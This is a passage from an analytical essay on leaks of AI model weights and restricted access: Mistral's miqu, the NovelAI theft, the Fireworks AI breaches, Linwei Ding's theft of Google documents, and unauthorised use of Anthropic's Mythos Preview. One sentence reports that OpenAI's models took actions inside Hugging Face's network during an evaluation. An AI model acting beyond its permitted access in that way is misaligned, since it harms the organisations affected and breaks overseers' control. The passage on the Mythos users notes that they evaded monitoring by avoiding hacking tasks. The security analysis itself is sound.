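On Mensch's account, the files leaked through a customer; nobody broke into Mistral, and none of its staff took anything. The outcome therefore depended on how that customer chose and supervised the people with access to the files, not on Mistral's own security.

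Giving copies to a few customers is much safer than giving them to thousands of researchers, but the risk depends on how many people handle the files, not how many customers sign contracts. If five customers each let 20 employees handle the files, 100 people have access, none of whom the developer has hired or vetted. If each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the files on, the figure invented earlier for LLaMA's recipients, the chance of a leak is about 10%, compared with 98% for 4,000 recipients.

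The employee seems to have leaked the weights out of enthusiasm rather than for money. A contract may do little to restrain someone who thinks they are doing the public a favour, because they may not consider the legal risk at all.

A developer can instead keep the weights and sell only the model's outputs, as Mistral did with Mistral Medium. Some customers will not accept this, typically because they do not want to send confidential data to another company's servers. Mensch did not say whether that was why the early customer was given the weights.

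### Whether the leak was harmless

Mensch's statement could support the defence that the public gained little it did not already have. The model was old, Mistral had "distributed [it] quite openly", and the company also gave away other models.

The argument that the model was old is the weaker one. Its main training had finished only four months earlier, and The Decoder reported that it was at least as good as Mixtral in most tests. The "old" model was therefore probably better than any Mistral had published. If a developer's unpublished models are ahead of its public ones, a leaked older model can still be better than anything publicly available.

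Mistral published Mistral 7B and Mixtral but kept Mistral Medium closed. According to Fortune (2025), critics accused it of abandoning open source in 2024, when it released several closed models through Microsoft's cloud service. "Quite openly" can only mean openly among customers, since the public first saw the model when miqudev posted it. By May 2026, more than two years after the January 2024 leak, Mistral had posted the weights of a Medium model itself (Mistral AI, *Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B*).

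The leak does seem to have been harmless in the sense that matters most for a limit on dangerous models, because miqu could not do anything very dangerous. It was weaker than GPT-4. In tests published around the same time, OpenAI found that GPT-4 gave people at most a little help in planning a biological attack, and RAND found that the language models it tested gave no more help than an internet search. The visible results of the leak were fine-tuned models, merged models and a lot of role-play.

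It was also partly luck that the leaked model was old. Mistral had trained it to win its first customers, when its only public model was a tenth of the size, so it was probably the company's best model when those customers received it. Early-access customers get new models before anyone else, and if the employee had leaked this one in the first week, it would still have been new.

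## NovelAI, 2022, and Fireworks AI, 2026: weights reached by intruders

Meta and Mistral had both given their weights to someone before those weights became public, but NovelAI and Fireworks AI had not. Intruders broke into NovelAI in October 2022, and its image model was soon free for anyone to download. Four years later, intruders at Fireworks reached "incomplete" models belonging to some of its customers. As of early December 2026, there were no known reports that anyone had published them.

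### The break-in at NovelAI

NovelAI was a small company selling AI-assisted storytelling when it launched an image generator on 3 October 2022. The generator was very good at anime, which angered people on Japanese Twitter. NovelAI's community manager, Virginia Hilton, told Nieman Lab that its improvement over other image models "can be scary". Around this time, the company also paused the service for emergency maintenance. Nieman Lab attributed the pause to a spike in traffic, so it was apparently not a response to the break-in.

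The break-in came on 6 October, three days after the launch. NovelAI announced that an intruder had accessed its GitHub account, where it kept its code, and its "secondary repositories", and taken proprietary software and source code. A Hugging Face user, stopleakedmodel (2023), later repeated the date and places in the title of a complaint, *2022年10月6日NovelAIのGitHubとセカンダリリポジトリ不正なアクセスで学習済みモデルが流出*, and added that trained models had leaked too. GitHub blocks ordinary files larger than 100 MB, so the weights, which were several gigabytes, were probably in the secondary repositories. It is not publicly known who the intruder was or how they got in.

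A torrent of the files then appeared on 4chan, as torrents of LLaMA would five months later. Hobbyists could run this model without shrinking it first, because image generators of the time were small enough for an ordinary gaming graphics card. They also had the company's code, which removed most of the guesswork about how to run the weights.

NovelAI built its model by changing the design and training of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights were already public. The theft therefore exposed these changes, which were most of what NovelAI had to sell. Unlike Mistral, NovelAI lost its newest product, in the first week after its release.

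NovelAI described some of its changes to Stable Diffusion in a technical blog post, including one to how the model processes a prompt. Stable Diffusion runs the prompt through the layers of a text encoder called CLIP and uses the last layer's output to guide the picture. NovelAI used the second-to-last layer's output, as Google had done in its Imagen model. Anyone running the stolen weights had to make the same change to get the intended pictures, and hobbyists' programs soon offered it as a setting called "clip skip".

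### Tracing the descendants

The best-known suspected descendant of the leaked NovelAI weights is Anything V3.0, an anime model that spread in November 2022. Some of the evidence for this link is much stronger than the rest.

The accusations prove little. The complaint that NovelAI's owner sent to Google that month was about its own leaked files. A Hugging Face user then quoted it on Anything V3.0's page to use it against that model.

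Behaviour is slightly better evidence. Anything V3.0 works best with the same "clip skip" setting as NovelAI's model, and both respond to the tags that anime fans use to label pictures. But NovelAI had publicly explained the CLIP change, so another developer could have copied it without the weights, and independent hobbyist models had learned the same tags from the same fan sites.

The most telling clue linking Anything V3.0 to NovelAI is its decoder, the component that turns the generator's compressed version of a picture into pixels. Users reported that this decoder was identical to the one in the NovelAI files. Developers who train separately do not end up with identical files, so if the report is right, whoever packaged Anything V3.0 had a copy of at least some of NovelAI's files. A matching decoder doesn't prove that the main network also came from NovelAI.

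Comparing the main networks could settle the matter, and unlike the people who puzzled over miqu, investigators here can download both models. All models trained from Stable Diffusion resemble each other, because this kind of training moves most weights only slightly, so investigators need to compare how each model's weights changed from Stable Diffusion's. Suppose a weight is 0.300 in Stable Diffusion and 0.340 in NovelAI's model. An independent model might have it at 0.290 or 0.310. A half-and-half merge of NovelAI's model with plain Stable Diffusion would have it at 0.320, half of NovelAI's change. One such match could be a coincidence, but the same pattern across hundreds of millions of weights could hardly be one.

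Stolen weights become harder to trace when people merge models that are themselves merges. stopleakedmodel posted the 2023 complaint on the page of endlessMix, another community model, and warned that uploaders were responsible for pirated copies and that people who posted pictures made with them might be too. The choice of page implies that endlessMix descends from the stolen weights, but the text of the complaint is hidden and its title doesn't prove it. endlessMix carried the open licence that came with Stable Diffusion, so if it does contain NovelAI's work, people who downloaded it had no obvious way to tell.

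NovelAI survived the theft, and in November 2023 it released a third version of its image model, built on a newer and larger Stable Diffusion. *NovelAI Diffusion V3*, a community guide, lists the higher resolution and newer design that distinguish V3 from "the NAI leak", and discusses why V3 was so much better than anything people could run at home. This is one enthusiast's opinion, but it suggests that thirteen months after the theft, the stolen weights and everything descended from them had fallen behind the company's own service.

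### Two intrusions at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI is a much larger business. It was founded in 2022, has more than 10,000 customers, and reached a valuation of $17.5 billion in July 2026. It runs mostly open-weight AI models for companies that don't want to manage servers themselves, and it lets customers train their own versions.

On 6 October 2026, Fireworks discovered that somebody was misusing its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that the intruder had used them to read settings for evaluation jobs, which customers run to test a model's performance. Those settings included keys and access tokens that customers had stored there. Fireworks has not disclosed how the intruder got the credentials.

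The second intrusion came through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The provider had its own security incident on 23 October, and the next day an intruder used it to reach the machines and run what Fireworks called "an unauthorized workload". According to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the company's updated bulletin, Fireworks noticed the same day and saw no successful entry to its customer-facing systems after 25 October. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the second breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

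Fireworks' account of the damage grew between its first bulletin in October and the update on 9 November:

| | First bulletin, October | Update, 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' stored keys and tokens | Accessed, limited number of accounts | Accessed, limited number of accounts |
| Account and billing records | No sign of access | Accessed |
| Customers' datasets | No evidence of access | Accessed, limited number of accounts |
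| Customers' models | No evidence of access | Incomplete weights accessed, limited number of accounts |
| Prompts and answers passing through the service | No evidence of access | No evidence of access |

The first bulletin reported "no evidence" three days into the investigation, when investigators often have not finished looking, so it was not necessarily careless. But a customer who read it in October and concluded that its own model was safe may have been wrong for a month.

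### What "incomplete" could mean

Fireworks wrote that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, as quoted by Claims Journal. David and the Chinese summaries say this meant model weights. Fireworks did not publicly name the customers or the models.

"Incomplete" is ambiguous, and two Chinese reporters translated it differently. 杨 chose a word that means unfinished, while 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, chose one that means not whole. The difference affects whether the files are usable. Training programs save the weights at intervals, and a copy saved near the end of training may work almost as well as the final model, but a model with a third of its weights missing usually doesn't work at all.

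A third possibility involves LoRA, which many companies use to adapt an open model. The small file of added numbers is incomplete by itself, but a thief could download the open model for free and combine the two.

It is also unclear when the intruder reached the weights. Claims Journal ties them to the first breach, while Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, lists datasets and "other AI-related data" after describing the second. An intruder who could open the weight files may not have copied them, and a file of many gigabytes takes longer to copy than a password. According to Greig's headline, Fireworks says hackers stole data, but this doesn't establish that they took any weights. The intruder is therefore confirmed to have reached the weights and may also have stolen them.

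Even if the intruder copied everything, the harm to the public would probably be small. Fireworks' main business is open models, so a typical customer's private model there is likely to be an open model with some extra training. That training may be a valuable trade secret, but it would rarely add a dangerous ability that the open model lacked.

### What a criminal group might want with weights

NovelAI's stolen files were posted free on a message board, which suggests that the thief was not after money. The motive could have been a grudge, a belief that such tools should be free, or a wish to impress strangers. But the thief might also have posted the files after failing to sell them or blackmail the company.

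Fireworks attributed its early October breach to a known criminal group that was after money. Claims Journal reported that the company gave no information about who was responsible for the second breach. Fireworks did write that "the unauthorized third party" had come in through the cloud provider. The word "the" may suggest that it meant the same group, but this is weak evidence.

The company described its breaches as part of a wave of attacks called LLMjacking, in which criminals steal access to paid AI models and resell it, leaving the victim to pay the bill. Greig reports that Google's threat researchers and its incident-response firm Mandiant saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day and up to $1 million in total at some organisations. Some groups have begun to specialise in breaking in, and others in reselling the access.

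LLMjacking resellers do not need weights, because they sell access to a working service that already runs on someone else's computers. Someone who stole weights would still have to pay for computers to run them on, or hijack some. The keys and tokens taken in the first breach fit the LLMjacking pattern much better than the incomplete models do, and the intruders may have come across the models while looking for keys.

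A victim can revoke a stolen token in minutes, but not a copied model. A group that already resells access could therefore run a stolen model for its own customers, with no safeguards and no risk of the owner cutting it off. It would have a reason to keep the weights secret, since publishing them would give its product to every competitor.

Selling the files is harder. A buyer wants proof that the model works, and a large company risks ruin if it is caught with a rival's weights. Each buyer can also resell the files and undercut the thief, so the price is highest while only one party has the model and can quickly fall to nothing.

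A group that extorts the developer doesn't need to find a buyer. It threatens to publish the weights unless the developer pays. Extortion is the most worrying of the commercial motives for a limit on open release, because the group has a reason to carry out its threat even when publishing the model earns it nothing. If it never published after a refusal, victims would soon stop paying. Paying may not help much, since the developer can't check that the group has deleted its copies. A developer that has promised to withhold a dangerous model might also have to pay criminals to keep that promise.

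Finally, a group might publish the weights for free, to advertise its skill or because they are no longer valuable to it. A superseded model is worth little to a reseller but may still be useful to someone planning an attack.

All of this is inferred from incentives. No ransom demand or offer to sell weights has become public in the Fireworks case, and the group may have had no plan for the weights. The point for policy is that a thief who wants money may end up publishing weights without having wanted to.

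### Why a hosting company adds to the risk

Companies use hosts because running models is hard. Bordeaux (2026), in *Fireworks AI*, a profile for an investment firm, argues that businesses which use existing models increasingly struggle to run them reliably and cheaply rather than to build them. But a host that runs a customer's private model also becomes responsible for keeping it safe, as Mistral's early customer was for miqu.

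Some precautions that protect a customer's other data do not work for weights. Fireworks has a policy of "zero data retention" for several of its services, under which it doesn't keep prompts and answers after processing them. This may be why it found no evidence that the intruders had seen any prompts or answers. A host can't delete a model's weights after each request because it needs them for the next one, so a usable copy has to stay somewhere in its systems for as long as the customer uses the service.

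A host also holds models for many customers at once. As an invented example, suppose ten developers each have an independent 2% chance of a break-in every year, and every break-in exposes the weights. The chance that at least one of the ten models leaks in a given year is about 18%. If all ten developers also place copies with a single host that has the same 2% risk, the chance rises to about 20%, but a break-in at the host exposes all ten models. If each developer uses a different host instead, there are twenty places to break into and the chance is about 33%. Sharing one host makes the worst outcome much worse, but if a single release would defeat an agreement, it may be safer than using separate hosts.

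The shared host is only that safe if its suppliers are secure too. The second Fireworks breach began at a supplier that Fireworks' customers may have had no contract with and may not have known by name. A developer can inspect its host's security before handing over a model, but it can rarely inspect the host's suppliers, which the host may later change.

A company that never gives its host a copy of its weights can still put them at risk by giving the host an access key. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had given Fireworks such a key, and Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* recounts that an attacker obtained it from Fireworks. According to David, the key opened a store of records of Cursor's coding agent's work, some of which contained passwords or similar credentials that nobody had removed. The attacker used these to plant a tampered version of another company's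 software in Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about eleven hours on 29 October. Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l'origine d'une cyberattaque* (2026) reported that the stolen key had provided a route to several internal systems as well as customer data. If one of those systems had stored private weights, the attacker might have reached them through the same chain of keys.

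Similarly, on 7 October an intruder used valid credentials belonging to Uber's AI vendor to read drivers' licence data in a cloud environment Uber had built for the vendor. Uber's alarms did not go off because the intruder appeared to be the vendor. Fireworks had discovered the misuse and started to contain it the day before. Uber, Cursor and Notion all traced their incidents to Fireworks, but David cautions that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three.

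The customer may also hear about a breach late. *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), by the workplace software company Notion, gives a timeline. Fireworks first told Notion on 2 November that intruders had reached a small set of its data, which turned out to be artificial test data. Notion disconnected its systems by the next morning, and on 4 November it deleted everything it had stored with Fireworks. On 6 November, Fireworks warned that real customer data might be involved. It did not confirm until 8 November which dataset the intruders had reached, one containing customers' conversations with Notion's AI. Notion acted quickly, but the intruders had already reached the data. A developer in the same position could learn that its model had been stolen only after strangers had begun to download it.

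Another host, Hugging Face, which stores much of the world's open-weight AI, was breached in July 2026. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its models had taken actions inside Hugging Face's network during an evaluation. The intrusion reached some internal datasets and credentials, but Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face explained that it had analysed the attack with an open-weight model on its own machines, so that none of the credentials involved left its systems.

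A developer is not always safer storing its own weights. NovelAI stored its own and lost them to intruders in the week of its launch. A small company may well get better security from a large host than it could afford by itself, and Fireworks caught the second intrusion within a day. But if the developer also keeps its own copy, the host's security doesn't protect that copy, and an intruder has to breach only the less secure of the two.

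## Linwei Ding at Google: an employee who took AI secrets without publishing them

Unlike the intruders at NovelAI and Fireworks AI, Linwei Ding was an employee with permission to use his company's systems. Google hired him in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he copied more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account and began pursuing business ventures in China. The files were not model weights, and no evidence has emerged that he published them or gave them to anyone.

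### What Ding took

The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) gives the most detailed account. An indictment contains only accusations, but a jury later found that Ding had stolen trade secrets in all seven categories it lists. Three categories cover the TPU, a chip that Google designs for AI, and the machines and software built around it. Two cover Google's systems for GPUs, the AI chips it buys from another company. The last two cover a network card that moves data quickly between machines, and the card's software.

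These documents would help someone learn how Google joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer that can train a large model. None of them contained the weights needed to run Gemini, Google's model.

Published counts of the files differ widely. When prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of theft in March 2024, they cited more than 500 files (US Department of Justice, *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*). By the end of the trial, the government's total was 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages (Courthouse News, *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*). Prosecutors argued that 105 of those were trade secrets (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026). The figure of "more than two thousand pages" in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found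 Guilty of Economic Espionage* probably refers to those 105 documents.

Ding copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. Prosecutors said this helped him avoid immediate detection. A monitoring program that recognises a confidential file by its name or label could easily miss the same text in a new document.

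Less than a month after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, emailed Ding about a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. Ding spent the following winter in China, where he helped Rongshu look for investors. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which planned to build software for managing large groups of AI chips. That November, he circulated a company document that described Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company.

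### Nineteen months unnoticed

According to the US Department of Justice, Google logged employees' file transfers, required two forms of identification to log in, and restricted network access for staff travelling in China. It also used automated tools to compare where an employee's badge opened a door with where their account was in use.

Ding began uploading on 21 May 2022. Google discovered the uploads on or about 29 December 2023, more than nineteen months after the first and almost eight months after the last.

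Google had caught Ding doing something similar a few weeks earlier. On 2 December 2023, while in China, he uploaded more files to a second personal account, and Google noticed within six days. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work and did not intend to leave. On 8 December he signed a statement that he had searched all his devices and accounts and permanently deleted any confidential material. He did not mention the 1,000 files in the first account. That same day another employee, a former intern of Ding's according to Bloomberg Government, scanned Ding's badge at the office entrance so that Ding would seem to be at work in the United States.

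Six days later Ding booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January. He also downloaded the stolen files to his own computer. According to the US Department of Justice, he did this less than two weeks before he resigned, so he must have already signed the statement that he no longer had the files.

He resigned on 26 December. Three days later Google learned that he, as Zhisuan's chief executive, had presented the company to investors at a conference in Beijing. Google cut off his access and searched his network activity history only after learning this, and the search revealed the earlier uploads. The FBI searched his home on 6 January, the day before his flight.

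So Google's logs had already recorded the copying. The same search on 8 December would presumably have found it, but Google seems to have accepted Ding's signed statement instead. A public sales pitch exposed him, and an insider who steals for an employer or a government has no need to make one.

Ding's lawyers told the jury that Google had not guarded the documents well enough for them to count as trade secrets. They said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the files he copied, and that Google labelled confidential material inconsistently. Prosecutors had said that Google limited access to the trade secrets to staff who needed them. Both statements could be true, since most of the 1,255 documents were not among the 105 alleged secrets. The jury convicted Ding of theft, which means it thought Google's precautions were reasonable. Precautions can meet that standard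 without being nearly strong enough to stop a determined insider.

### The verdict and the sentence

On 29 January 2026, after an eleven-day trial and three hours of deliberation, the jury convicted Ding of seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended to benefit a foreign government, or knew that the theft would. An FBI official called Ding's conviction the first on AI-related economic espionage charges.

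On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven of Ding's espionage convictions and upheld those for theft, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. At an earlier hearing, he had objected to the timing of the evidence. The government had told the jury that Ding committed the theft between May 2022 and April 2023, but its evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from September and October 2023. Prosecutors replied that the download in December 2023 was part of the same continuing crime, but Chhabria did not think they had presented it to the jury that way.

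The ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That makes Google's failure to notice look worse, since a trained spy would presumably have been harder to catch.

On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The judge also imposed a fine, which Miller reports as $2,500 and Business Today (2026) as $25,000. Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss, according to MLex (2026). They cited the judge's finding that Ding never used the documents to build a product.

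The State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's business network in October, while he was appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The five sanctioned entities, listed in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), are Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three businesses connected with it. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. The law behind the sanctions covers foreigners who take part in, support or benefit from major thefts of trade secrets, so the department did not have to show that Ding was working for the Chinese state.

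### Whether weights could leave the same way

The case is good evidence that an employee can get documents past a large company's checks for months. It is much weaker evidence that an employee could do the same with weights, mainly because weights are so much larger. At 3,000 characters of plain text per page, Ding's 14,000 pages would take up about 42 megabytes. One terabyte of weights is roughly 24,000 times as much. Diagrams and formatting would make the real PDFs larger, but they would still be far smaller than the weights. Pasting material into a notes application, as Ding did, also wouldn't work for a terabyte of numbers.

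Ding could also benefit from taking only some of the files, because a single design document is useful by itself, whereas an incomplete set of weights usually is not.

The size of model weights is less of an obstacle to someone who copies them slowly. Ding's main uploads stretched over 346 days, and copying a terabyte in that time would mean moving about 2.9 gigabytes a day, about the size of a high-definition film. At that rate, the largest of the leaked miqu files, at under 49 gigabytes, would have taken 17 days. Whether such transfers would raise an alarm depends on how the developer stores its weights and who can read them. Ding's case doesn't show whether they would, because prosecutors never accused him of trying to reach Google's weights.

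### Accusations at xAI and OpenAI

Two other cases involving engineers rest on accusations. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li, alleging that Li had copied confidential files about its chatbot, Grok, before leaving for a job at OpenAI. A federal judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Such an order protects the company while the case goes on and is not a finding of theft.

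On 9 October 2026 police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. TechSpot reported that month that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The engineer later pleaded not guilty, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng. A microphone could pick up a model's design, a password or a remark about where the company stores its files, but it cannot copy weights.

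### Keeping a secret or publishing it

Ding had a good reason not to publish what he took. He told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could reproduce Google's AI supercomputer, and the claim would have been worth little if anyone could download the plans.

A company or government that steals a model's weights has the same reason to keep them to itself, and publishing them would also alert the victim. Two parties then have the model instead of one, and the public still has no access to it, at least at first.

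Investigators can also sometimes contain a private theft. According to The Wire China, prosecutors at Ding's trial offered no evidence that he had forwarded the secrets to anyone, or even opened the notes after uploading them. The known copies were in his accounts and on his devices, and the FBI obtained warrants to search both. Meta had no comparable way to recover LLaMA from thousands of strangers' computers.

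But the model could also leak or be stolen from the second holder, whose security the original developer cannot inspect. The developer may not even know that the second holder has a copy. The second holder might also publish the weights later, once it has a better model or wants to hurt the developer.

Ding's theft of know-how affects a limit on release more slowly. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) explains that stolen research helps a rival catch up without paying for the work or waiting for it. In the earlier example of ten developers, such a theft would not make any of their models public, but it might help create an eleventh developer outside the agreement. Ding was nowhere near creating one. His lawyers pointed out that the judge thought he was apparently incapable of getting his start-up going.

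### How developers and Congress responded

AI companies have started hiring people who used to catch spies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation from November. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and someone who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI has run its corporate security since August 2025. Anthropic has hired from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the Superintelligence Lab's building.

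In a filing before its stock market listing, Anthropic disclosed that people had applied for jobs under false identities and that it expected more to try. It also warned that governments and competitors might pressure employees after they joined. Better checks on applicants would probably not have stopped Ding, who had worked at Google under his own name for three years before he uploaded the first file. Monitoring current staff fits his case better, though Google was already doing some of that.

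Congress held several hearings on the subject in 2026. In April, a former CIA officer told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a Google engineer had stolen AI secrets for China and used the technology to build a company (Macias, 2026, *Google engineer stole AI secrets for China, Senate hears in explosive testimony*). If the officer meant Ding, the judge's later findings contradict much of this testimony. Ding did found a company, but the judge found that he never used the documents to build a product and that the government had not proved he meant to help the Chinese state.

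In June, David Shedd, a former acting head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told the House committee on China that Beijing combines hacking, human spies, academic partnerships and investments to acquire American technology. Other participants cautioned against broad measures aimed at China (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*).

The House Intelligence Committee discussed the threat to AI companies on 21 July. Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, said that China's Ministry of State Security would now be "looking at frontier model companies", the developers of the most advanced AI. He argued that counterintelligence, the work of detecting and stopping foreign spies, had to extend to private companies because they now hold many of the most valuable secrets. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, blamed part of the delay on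 counterterrorism, which drew resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to place spies in American firms in the years after the September 11 attacks. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, expected AI to change how agencies detect human spies. He also wanted stricter enforcement of the limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would make stolen weights or designs harder to use.

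Defense One noted that the White House had told national security agencies to help protect American AI from foreign threats. The White House had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence programme for AI, although recent executive orders had given the FBI and the intelligence agencies that task for quantum research.

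## Claude Mythos Preview, 2026: unauthorised use of a deliberately restricted model

Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest recent case of a developer withholding a model because it thought the model dangerous. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations. A few people reportedly began using it without authorisation the same day. As far as is publicly known, they never obtained the weights.

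### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose language model that turned out to be very good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, programs that use those flaws to break in. Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, *System Card* (2026), gives this as the main reason for not releasing it. Without human help, the model could find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to a program's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to look for such flaws overnight and had working exploits by morning, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026).

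Software companies can use the same skill to find and fix flaws in their own products, so Anthropic wanted defenders to have the model first. It did not expect their lead to last, and warned in its launch announcement that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Anthropic restricted the model voluntarily. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it wrote for handling dangerous models, did not require it to withhold this one. Some people also doubted the danger. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, who runs the competing company OpenAI, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". But Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said it had used the preview to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities, so the ability was not just marketing.

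### Who could use it, and in what form

Anthropic gave access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software. The terms allowed them to use it only for cybersecurity. The US National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre reportedly also had access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026).

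The partners used the model through Anthropic's own service or the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, sending text to a server and receiving text back. They did not receive a copy of the weights. Those three cloud companies may have stored the weights to run the model, which would make them custodians, but a bank or browser maker using the service would not become one.

Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, according to the company's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

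### The unauthorised users

Bloomberg first reported the unauthorised use on 21 April in *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which relied on one anonymous source and documents its reporters had seen. The group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, so there is little doubt that the group could use the model.

The group's members belonged to a private Discord channel where people look for information about unreleased AI models. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models and had permission to use some of them for that work. The group used this person's access and guessed where the new model could be reached, based partly on details exposed in another company's data breach. Jeff Brown, a security expert quoted in IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), found the incident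 "almost disappointing in its ordinariness".

The source told Bloomberg that the group wanted to play with new models, not cause damage. It built simple websites and avoided cybersecurity tasks so that Anthropic would not notice, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*. The source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models. A live demonstration can't confirm how the group had used the model before, so the claim that its use was harmless depends largely on the group's word.

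Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no evidence that the activity went beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. Fireworks AI gave a similar early assurance in October and had to correct it a month later, but Anthropic's position had not changed after a week. On 28 April, California's cybersecurity centre said Anthropic had revoked the access and reported no other concerns about access controls (CAL-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026)). The centre's bulletin counts three unauthorised users, but it gives the wrong launch date, so the count may also be unreliable.

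The group therefore had the model for at least two weeks and at most three.

### If the contractor had held a copy

Mistral's early customer had the weights of miqu, and one of its employees made them permanently public by uploading them. If Anthropic's contractor had also held the weights of Mythos Preview, and its employee had shared them with the same group, those weights could have become permanently public too.

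Running the model would have been the first difficulty. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic did not disclose the size or architecture of the model's successor, Mythos 5, so outsiders can only guess what hardware would be needed. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters would take up 2,000 GB at 16 bits per parameter and 500 GB at 4 bits. Even the smaller version would need at least seven AI chips with 80 GB of memory each. Hobbyists don't have these at home, but they can rent them, and only one member of the group would have had to.

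With a private copy of the model, the group would also have had less reason to be careful, because Anthropic could not have monitored its use. The group said it stayed away from hacking because Anthropic might be watching. The monitoring apparently failed to expose these users, but fear of it still affected what they did.

Anthropic revoked the group's access within a week of Bloomberg's report. If the group had held the weights, the biggest difference would have been that Anthropic could not have stopped them from using the model this way.

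In June, Anthropic had to switch off a far more widely used service. On the 12th, the US government ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models for every customer (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)), because it could not check users' nationality in real time (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Anthropic thought the order was unjustified. Justified or not, nobody could have carried it out if the weights had been published, as the reposting of WizardLM-2 shows.

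A provider can also withdraw hosted access from some users but not others. During the June suspension, Cisco and the security company Dragos kept access to the older Mythos Preview while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost it, according to Constantin (2026), *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

### What cutting off access does not undo

A developer has to discover a problem before it can cut anyone off, and techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* points out that a reporter, not Anthropic, uncovered the access in April. A developer that hosts a model can log every request, but it doesn't necessarily keep the logs or check them.

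In June, Anthropic began requiring that all traffic on models of this class be kept for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) presents this as a defence against new attacks and attacks spread over many requests. Thirty days would have covered the whole April episode, but if the group had stayed hidden for two months, the records of its first weeks would have been gone. However, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, some vetted security customers could, for the time being, keep existing agreements that Anthropic would retain none of their data.

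Users whose access is revoked also keep whatever the model has already given them. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in Windows. At that speed, two weeks of continuous use would be enough for about 650 such exploits. Most flaws would be harder to exploit, but a criminal group would need only a few working exploits, which would remain effective until the software's makers fixed the flaws and users installed the updates.

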